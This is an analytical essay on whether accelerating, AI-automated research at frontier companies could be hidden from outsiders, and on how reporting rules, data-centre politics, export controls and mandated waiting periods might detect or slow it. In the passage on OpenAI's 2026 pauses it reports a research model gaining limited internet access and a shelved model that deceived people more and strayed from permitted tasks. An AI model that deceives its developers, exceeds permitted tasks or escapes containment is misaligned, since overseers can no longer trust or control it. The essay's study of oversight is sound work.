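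Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and can't get more. It uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. Each unit that serves customers earns $1 billion a year, so annual sales are $60 billion. The company then moves 20 of those units to research. If prices and efficiency stay the same, annual sales fall by a third, to $40 billion, while research compute rises by 50%. If AI does all the research and the company runs 50% more experiments and 50% more AI researchers, progress might speed up by about 50%.

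Statisticians would have trouble seeing this. The lost $20 billion is less than 0.1% of output in an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's. Statisticians count a company's research as investment, but they value in-house research at its cost. A year in which the company made a decade of progress could therefore look the same in the national accounts as a year in which it discovered nothing.

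However, moving chips from customers to research can speed up research only to a limited extent. If the company stopped serving customers, research would have 100 units instead of 40, a one-time 2.5-fold increase. Any further acceleration would have to come from better software, which usually lets each chip serve more customers too. If efficiency doubled, the 40 units left for customers could do as much as 80 did before. Even at three quarters of the old price, sales would be back at $60 billion. So revenue could fall, stay flat or rise during a takeoff, and is a poor test for one.

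### How long a company could hide its best models

There is good evidence that companies use their newest systems before the public does. METR could include unreleased models in its assessment of Anthropic only because Anthropic told it when most employees got access to each one. Companies can also get more out of a model than their customers do. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose guess that they run their AI with about 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users can.

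A company that keeps its best models to itself for long loses sales to its competitors, and it needs those sales to pay for chips. Up to early 2026, there was no sign that AI companies were withholding AI from their customers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold on an annualised basis in the first part of 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

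Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter, and expected it to pick up again in the fourth. Growth would slow if a company moved chips from customers to research, but also if it couldn't keep growing tenfold. AI companies publish too little about how they divide their compute for outsiders to tell which happened.

Regular releases would also reveal a takeoff. If a company progressed at ten times the old pace and released a model every three months, each release would contain two and a half years of progress, about the gap between GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT. Customers would notice that immediately. To hide a takeoff for a year, the company would have to stop releasing its best models or weaken them, and its staff would have to keep quiet. But a takeoff that lasted only a few months could be mostly over before the next scheduled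 release.

### Money, chips and power

Research on this scale also needs a lot of money, hardware and electricity, which are hard to hide. In November 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. About 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's stock-market filing. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to cover about a sixth of them, so it can't keep buying compute for long without customers or investors.

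Some of these deals become public through other companies. *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction by the investor site Augment from before Anthropic's actual filing was public, lists a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $1.25 billion a month for compute. A filing by SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, revealed the contract. To keep its spending secret, a developer would therefore need its suppliers, lenders and landlords to keep it secret too.

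But chip purchases show only what goes into AI research. A software-driven takeoff by definition needs no new chips, so one could begin without any rise in Nvidia's revenue. The company's boom fits equally well with a doubled pace at Anthropic and with Google DeepMind's finding that its own pace had not changed. Electricity use has the same weakness, because a power company can measure how much a data centre draws but not whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to develop the next model. Chip purchases and electricity use make it very hard for a company to hide that it can do research on a huge scale, but they don't show how fast the research is going.

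### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their business and its risks in writing. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of this description, called an S-1, to the American securities regulator. Investors could not read the S-1 until October 26, almost five months later.

The S-1 openly discusses automating AI research. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Cotra quotes a statement that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic's investors therefore had written notice, shortly before the sale, that AI might have doubled the company's pace.

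Warnings in such a document are usually weak evidence, since companies list almost any conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the one for Meta's share sale, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One of the listed risks is that the company's technology could endanger humanity. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic nevertheless played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The statement about the threshold is more informative than the general warnings because it refers to a definition in a published policy and to the near future, although investors had no way to check it themselves.

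### What prices would show if investors expected a takeoff

Investors who believed in a coming takeoff would change what they buy, and prices could reveal this even if nobody announced anything. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that the best place to look is long-term interest rates after inflation. These should rise if people expect to be much richer, and also if they expect to be dead, since neither group has much reason to save. In the standard economic model, the interest rate is roughly

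i + θg + x

Here i is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra percentage point of either growth or extinction risk raises the interest rate by about one point.

In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term interest rates that investors did not expect AI to transform the world within 30 years, for better or worse. The rates were evidence of what investors expected, but they didn't show whether those expectations were correct.

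To see how strong the signal should be, suppose that i is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. Without a takeoff, consumption grows 2% a year. In a takeoff that reaches the whole economy, it grows 2% a year for five years and then 30% a year for the next five. The table shows the ten-year interest rate for different beliefs about how likely such a takeoff is.

| Chance investors give to the takeoff | Ten-year interest rate | Steady growth that would produce the same rate |
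|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 16.3% | 15.2% |

If investors were sure of a takeoff, interest rates would be unmistakably higher. But a 10% chance of one would raise them by less than a percentage point, because a bond's fixed payment is worth little to people who have become very rich, so the possibility of a takeoff has less influence on what they will pay for the bond today. An ordinary boom with growth of 2.7% would raise rates as much, and so could larger government deficits or heavy borrowing by AI companies to build data centres. The ten-year rate in the Stanford lab's data is elevated but within its historical range, so we can't tell from it whether investors see a modest chance of a takeoff.

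Interest rates are also a weak sign of a takeoff inside AI companies because they respond to expected consumption, which could take years to catch up with what AI can do. An investor who knew that a laboratory was making ten years of progress in one year, but expected slow adoption, might not demand a much higher rate on a ten-year loan. If the laboratory kept its progress secret, most investors could not react to it at all.

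Share prices are more directly related to AI companies but even harder to interpret. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At 20 times yearly profit, a fairly ordinary ratio for a large company, Anthropic would need to earn about $88 billion a year to justify that value. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in one quarter. Investors could therefore justify Anthropic's price by expecting it to become one of the world's most profitable companies, without expecting a takeoff.

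A takeoff also wouldn't necessarily make shares more valuable. Higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today, competition might pass most of the benefits to customers, and shares are worthless if everyone dies. At most, prices can show that many investors have changed their minds, and we would need other evidence to tell why.

### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 is the best available test of how much outsiders would see of a takeoff. Mowshowitz concedes that a careful observer who saw only the public models could have mistaken the acceleration for a one-time jump with Mythos. Outsiders knew that a strong model had come out, but they lacked the data to tell whether the next ones would keep arriving faster.

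The company's public and private reports also differed in emphasis. The public version of the August risk report put the speed-up from AI below twofold. The private version, as quoted by Brinsa, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two statements are compatible, because the private central estimate was also slightly below two. But Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a factor of two, so the public version left out uncertainty about what readers most needed to know, which was whether the speed-up had reached that threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

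METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI's research ability, a staff survey and the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it, which is the kind of acceleration METR then found in October.

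METR's October assessment gave the public a much better view, but the redactions meant readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. His defence, which is serious as well as convenient, was that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

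Outside scrutiny also depended on Anthropic's consent. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR in, and that most information about the technology and its risks has come from the companies themselves. President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. For an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In its later assessment of acceleration, METR could at least disclose where Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended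 on them.

Outsiders did learn about the acceleration, but late. The pace rose after October 2025, and Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up in August 2026. On November 5, METR published its estimate, along with its judgement that the models of July 15, almost four months earlier, had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Some delay was unavoidable, because nobody can measure a change in slope from one or two models. But the information came out largely because Anthropic chose to publish some of it and let METR see more. A company that wanted to hide the same acceleration could have withheld both the August report and its internal benchmark scores, leaving outsiders with only the ambiguous record of its public models.

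The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports this as a way for legislators to see the full assessment. A subpoena could compel the company to hand over documents it would never publish. However, legislators have to know there is something worth asking for, and in this case they knew because Anthropic had cooperated.

### What the law requires

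Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or do not specify which indicators companies must report. They name the three main sets of rules: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, goes furthest in addressing internal use. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. But developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make the model available to others.

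These summaries cover risk, not the pace of research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, even if those models had crossed the early warning threshold. A company in that position could truthfully tell California that the risk was low without mentioning that its research had doubled in pace. A three-month reporting schedule would also be too slow in a takeoff.

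New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. This deadline wouldn't help reveal a takeoff that involved no incident. Companies that sign the voluntary European code report on a model's risks around the time they put it on the market. They may therefore not have to submit the main report on a model while they keep it for their own research.

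### Indicators of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that would let companies and governments report more specific information. Some come from experiments, such as AI's scores on research tasks, and others come from staff surveys, monitoring of daily work or company records. The table shows five that could help detect a takeoff, along with something else that could cause the same change in each.

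| Indicator | Expected change as AI takes over research | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Falls faster each year | Algorithms that work better because training runs got bigger |
| How the company divides its compute | More goes to running AI inside the company | A new training method in which models generate more text |
| Compute's share of research spending | Rises | Higher chip prices |
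| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Number of human researchers | Falls | Budget cuts |

Only the first of these indicators measures progress itself. The others show how far the company has handed its research to AI, which can happen without any acceleration. The number of researchers may be the least useful for early warning, since one of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed thought hiring was the biggest cause of the company's speed-up. A company that is speeding up may hire more people for a while, because each can get more done.

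The division of compute looks more promising to monitor. The share of OpenAI's research compute used by its coding agents rose a hundredfold within six months, which neither its revenue nor its chip purchases would have revealed. A regular report on how much compute goes to customers, training, experiments and automated researchers would have revealed it. Such a report would also show whether a company was moving chips away from customers, as we would expect if the argument for a hidden takeoff is right.

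Chan, Padarath and colleagues stress that several indicators together are more informative than one, since none tracks automation perfectly. For example, it would be worrying if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to launch, while people found more defects in its work. Companies may be reluctant to publish such figures, because they reveal strategy or embarrassing failures. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly combining the figures for the whole industry. They recommend starting with four indicators: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the division of compute, and compute's share of spending. Confidential reporting would largely answer McCandlish's objection, since competitors would not see the details. But industry totals could hide a takeoff at one company,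 so a government that wants early warning needs each company's figures.

Outsiders can estimate some indicators from public sources, especially staff numbers and how a company divides its compute. These estimates would be rough, but a government could compare them with what the company reports.

Even with good figures, people still have to decide how to respond to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported figures on staff productivity, on AI's role in development and on how well people can oversee its agents, but has not proposed values at which they would trigger limits. The company's twofold threshold applies to the overall pace of progress, which is harder to measure than most of these figures and takes longer. Limits tied to something a company can count every week, such as the share of research that AI does with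 only high-level supervision, could take effect sooner, but the company could also manipulate that number more easily.

Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that governments could go beyond reports by requiring independent experts to evaluate a model before the company uses it internally, or by placing auditors inside the companies with the most capable research systems. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants. An inspector inside an AI company could see a new model on the day the company's researchers started using it, without waiting for a release, a quarterly summary or an invitation.

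## How local and trade politics limit computing power

Voters and governments can slow AI progress without meaning to. Much of the political opposition AI companies faced in 2026 came from disputes about electricity bills, water and trade with China, not concern about automated research. These disputes affect how many chips a company can install, and nearly every part of AI R&D needs chips.

### Votes against data centres

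On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Opponents of data centres won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

The measures vary widely in strength. Voters approved 27 that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 20 megawatts of power or exceed set limits on land or water. Voters also defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres, including four that would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio, for industry. Nine of the 40 results are only advisory.

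Ohio held 21 of the votes. Four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). These bans allow small data centres but exclude any site big enough to train a frontier model. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

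Voters told reporters that they worried about water, land, noise and the strain on local power grids. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. A developer can address some of these complaints without building less, for example by supplying its own power or choosing a site far from homes. Voters who objected to the AI itself would be harder to satisfy.

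### State pauses, permits and power

State governments can stop far more construction than towns can. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). For up to a year, it halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. At the time, data centres and other large users were seeking more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections in the state. Legislators in 14 states have introduced bills to restrict data centres. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium before New York acted, but the governor vetoed it.

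Texas went from courting the industry to restricting it within a year. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott said he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development" (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026). On August 3, 2026, he stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until they had gone through an audit of their power use, water use and tax breaks. In September he extended the pause to environmental permits. The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). The August order did not affect many projects, but KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) put the number of large data centres facing delays at about 300.

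Abbott lost the election in November, and ten days later his office let regulators resume reviewing environmental permits. The pause may return, because governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). The grid operator plans to report its full findings on December 10.

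### How much capacity is late or lost

Researchers who track cancelled projects agree that opposition is costing developers more, but disagree about how much. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites a count by the firm Relae, which found that community opposition stopped 16 American projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments refused permission for seven of the 16 and used zoning bans to stop four, and developers withdrew the other five.

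Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts cancellations in the same quarter at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure. Heatmap News thinks this is probably too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, and projects worth roughly $1 trillion still face opposition.

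Comparing the $260 billion of cancellations with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026 exaggerates the loss. The $800 billion is one year's spending, while a cancelled data centre might have taken several years to build, or might never have found the money or power it needed. Its developer may also build the same capacity somewhere else.

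Late capacity is a better guide to how many chips companies can run. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports a July estimate by the energy analysts Currence that 30–50% of the large-scale capacity due to open in 2026 would be late. Developers had scheduled about 16 gigawatts for 2026, but only about 5 were under construction. A data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so the other 11 gigawatts were very unlikely to open by December, and the estimate may be too low.

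Local opposition accounts for only part of the delay. Currence also blames construction bottlenecks and a shortage of electricity, which would exist without that opposition. Many developers now avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. Fewer than 10% of announced projects would get some or all of their power this way, but those projects make up nearly half of announced capacity.

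Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that construction is still growing despite cancellations and moratoria. The evidence therefore suggests slower growth in compute than developers planned, rather than a halt, but nobody has measured how much slower.

### Export controls on chips

Trade policy affects which countries get the chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance levels and of the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. The US government banned exports of one of these, the H800, in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced it with the even weaker H20.

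The American government then loosened its policy. It began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but allowed sales again that summer. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. A rule of January 2026 implemented this by having officials review licence applications case by case rather than refuse them by default. The rule capped the number of chips relative to American sales and kept refusal as the default for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying American chips, partly to help domestic chipmakers.

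US export controls on chips did not stop Chinese companies from building strong models. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, and that the final run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, which usually take most of the compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

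DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that worked around the H800's slow connections to other chips. This supports the idea that researchers short of chips will look for methods that suit the ones they have. It is weaker evidence that they can keep up with better-equipped rivals, since DeepSeek could also build on methods that others had published.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Export controls on chips probably explain some of that gap, but American companies also had more money and an earlier start. Chinese companies have used chips bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in, or rented in other countries. There is no good estimate of how much further along Chinese companies would be without the controls.

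Export controls are more likely to change where a takeoff happens than whether it happens. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell American companies the chips it is barred from selling to Chinese ones, so the controls don't necessarily reduce the world's supply. They could even speed up the leading American developers slightly.

### From fewer chips to slower progress

To see how much a shortage of new chips would slow AI, suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, close to their recent rates. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, or about 3.6 doublings, of which 2 come from compute and 1.6 from software.

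Suppose that politics cuts the growth of compute from two doublings a year to one. Compute then doubles each year instead of quadrupling, and effective compute grows sixfold instead of twelvefold. Because software still contributes 1.6 doublings a year, the total falls from 3.6 doublings to 2.6, which slows progress by about 28%. A level of AI that was two years away would take about two years and nine months.

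The table also includes a case in which automation triples the growth rate of software efficiency, so efficiency triples three times a year, a 27-fold gain. The figures in brackets show the pace of progress relative to the original twelvefold growth.

| Growth of compute each year | Growth of effective compute with software at its old rate | Growth of effective compute with software three times as fast |
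|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 12-fold (1.0) | 108-fold (1.9) |
| Twofold | 6-fold (0.7) | 54-fold (1.6) |
| None | 3-fold (0.4) | 27-fold (1.3) |

Even if nobody installed another chip, tripling the rate of software improvement would make progress a third faster than before. On these figures, no restriction on new data centres could cancel the effect of automation. Software improving about 2.3 times as fast as before would be enough to make up for a complete stop in compute growth.

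That conclusion depends on software progress continuing at its new rate without more chips. It fails if experiments are what limits progress, because compute then determines both the size of training runs and the number of experiments that companies can run to find better software. Suppose each threefold gain in efficiency takes four times as many experiments as the last. Companies have managed one such gain a year because their compute also quadrupled each year. If they get no more chips and each experiment needs as much compute as before, the next gain takes four years and the one after it takes 16.

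AI could still help by designing better experiments. If it tripled what researchers learn from each experiment, the next gain would take 16 months instead of four years. But with no growth in training compute either, AI would progress at only a third of its original pace, and the following gain would take more than five years. In this case, a lack of new chips would prevent a fast takeoff even with unlimited AI researchers.

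An intermediate case uses the square-root rule from Cotra's calculation, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. If compute stops growing, researchers have a quarter of the experiment compute after one year that they would have had on the old trend, so software improves half as fast as it otherwise would. With automation's threefold boost, software progress falls to 1.5 times its old rate after one year and 0.75 times after two. Overall progress in the first year is still about the same as in a year at the original pace, but in the second year it is only about half as much. Further improvements in AI labour would reduce this decline. The effect of data-centre politics on a takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether labour can replace compute.

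### Relocation and timing

The delays reported so far imply a much smaller loss than even a halving of compute growth. Suppose compute is due to grow from one unit to four within a year, but 30–50% of the three new units arrive a year late. Compute then grows 2.5- to 3.1-fold, and progress that year is 10–19% slower. If the same share is late the next year, the first year's late units make up part of the shortfall, and compute again grows fourfold. Companies have less compute at any given date than planned, but its growth stays slower only if the delays keep getting worse or developers plan fewer projects.

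Moving projects to places that welcome data centres helps keep delays from getting worse. Local bans cover a tiny part of the United States, and a company can train a model far from its customers. However, places that welcome data centres can later restrict them, as Texas did. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, also voted to pause new applications, according to a headline on the page of DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Relocation helps less as more places close to new projects at once. It also takes time, because the developer needs new land, permits and power.

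Companies can keep using the chips they have already installed, which is a stronger reason to doubt that these politics could stop a takeoff. New York's moratorium and the Texas pauses applied to new projects and left existing chips in place. A software-driven takeoff needs no new chips, so restricting construction cannot stop one that is already possible. Restrictions could delay when one becomes possible, since companies still rely on growing compute to reach full automation. A company short of chips could also move some from serving customers to research, though it would lose revenue.

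Building rules also take time to affect computing power. At the usual construction times, a project that a town rejected in November 2026 would have opened in late 2027 or 2028 at the earliest. Several forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027, and software could then improve a great deal within months. If they are right, the 2026 votes will have almost no effect on how many chips companies have when a takeoff begins. But if full automation takes until the early 2030s, several years of slower construction could delay it noticeably and leave companies with fewer chips for experiments when it arrives.

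## Deliberate slowdowns and the competition against them

Restrictions on new data centres can't stop a takeoff that runs on existing chips. Stopping that kind of takeoff requires limits on the research itself. Political decisions could stop it even if every technical condition for a takeoff were met, but only if somebody with the power to slow the research notices the acceleration in time and wants to slow it. The slowdown would still fail if rivals carried on at full speed and overtook whoever slowed down.

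Whether the public notices an acceleration in time depends mostly on what AI companies disclose. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the public to a bystander who watches one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300, and may barely notice the difference. In 2026 Anthropic chose to let METR measure its acceleration, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer.

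### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Under the current rules, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training has no live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

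In September the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, or whether it does what its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

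A leading company can therefore stop frontier training without a law forcing it to. But the two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and the September one responded to a specific containment failure rather than to the speed of progress. Shelving a release costs a company sales but needn't slow its research, since it can keep training the successor.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The organisers of a November statement that calls it "not a safe AI company" cite this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). On November 30 the company partly reversed course. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect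 the model from theft and improve its alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

The six-week delay probably slows AI less than the 14-day wait, even though it is longer. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff.

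### What a required wait would do

Amodei wants a law requiring a much longer wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the November essay that announced these steps, proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period. Amodei calls the rule a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

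Suppose the law requires 75 days, the middle of that range. A round of improvement that now takes four months would then take about six and a half, or roughly 60% longer. If automation had already cut the round to 30 days, the requirement would lengthen it to 105 days, 3.5 times as long.

| Length of a round without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (1.1 times as long) | 195 days (1.6 times) |
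| 90 days | 104 days (1.2 times) | 165 days (1.8 times) |
| 30 days | 44 days (1.5 times) | 105 days (3.5 times) |
| 7 days | 21 days (3 times) | 82 days (12 times) |

A fixed wait holds back the most progress when progress is fastest. It also applies automatically, so nobody has to detect a takeoff for it to work.

The wait sets a minimum generation time, so at most 4.9 rounds fit into a year. A fast takeoff is still possible if each round brings a large enough gain.

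The table assumes that research stops during the wait, but it would continue because the company could go on using its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six generations of models and gets 84 days, which he already considers uselessly short. The simulated delay from a 14-day wait is less than half that.

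Lifland's results for the longer wait are similar. A wait of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This agreement is only weak support, because both calculations use a model from the same group. But the explanation for the small effect is convincing. When AI improves gradually, a model that is 75 days old is almost as useful as a new one, so the wait becomes a serious handicap only once a takeoff is well under way. At twice the old pace, a 75-day-old model is behind by what used to be five months of progress, and at ten times the old pace, by about two years.

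Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, the proposed wait would add a few months.

A cap on research compute might cause a longer delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable and the rest for purposes such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable, so the cap would leave it with less than a quarter as much for that work. Experiments and automated researchers both run on that compute, so the company couldn't make up for fewer experiments by running more researchers.

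### What governments have done and what they have proposed

The American government has already held back AI models without a new law. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the order in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, and calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed offline for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

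The government therefore has the power to stop a release at short notice. But it issued the orders out of concern about cyberattacks, and they limited who could use finished models, not how fast a company could build the next one. A company that can't sell a model may even have more chips left for research.

The Next Web reports in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers want these tools ready for later and do not ask for a slowdown now.

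Amodei did ask for one in September. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The November essay proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, the waiting period, and government power to block the training or use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

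*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for these proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The charge has some merit, because audits cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, and Amodei promised developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" in his September essay. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which applies to significantly more capable models and so burdens the leading developers most.

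Anthropic had also weakened its own case. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would require no licence for evaluators, let the government block a model only by proving in court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and override some state laws. Anthropic said the last provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Amodei now argues that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed.

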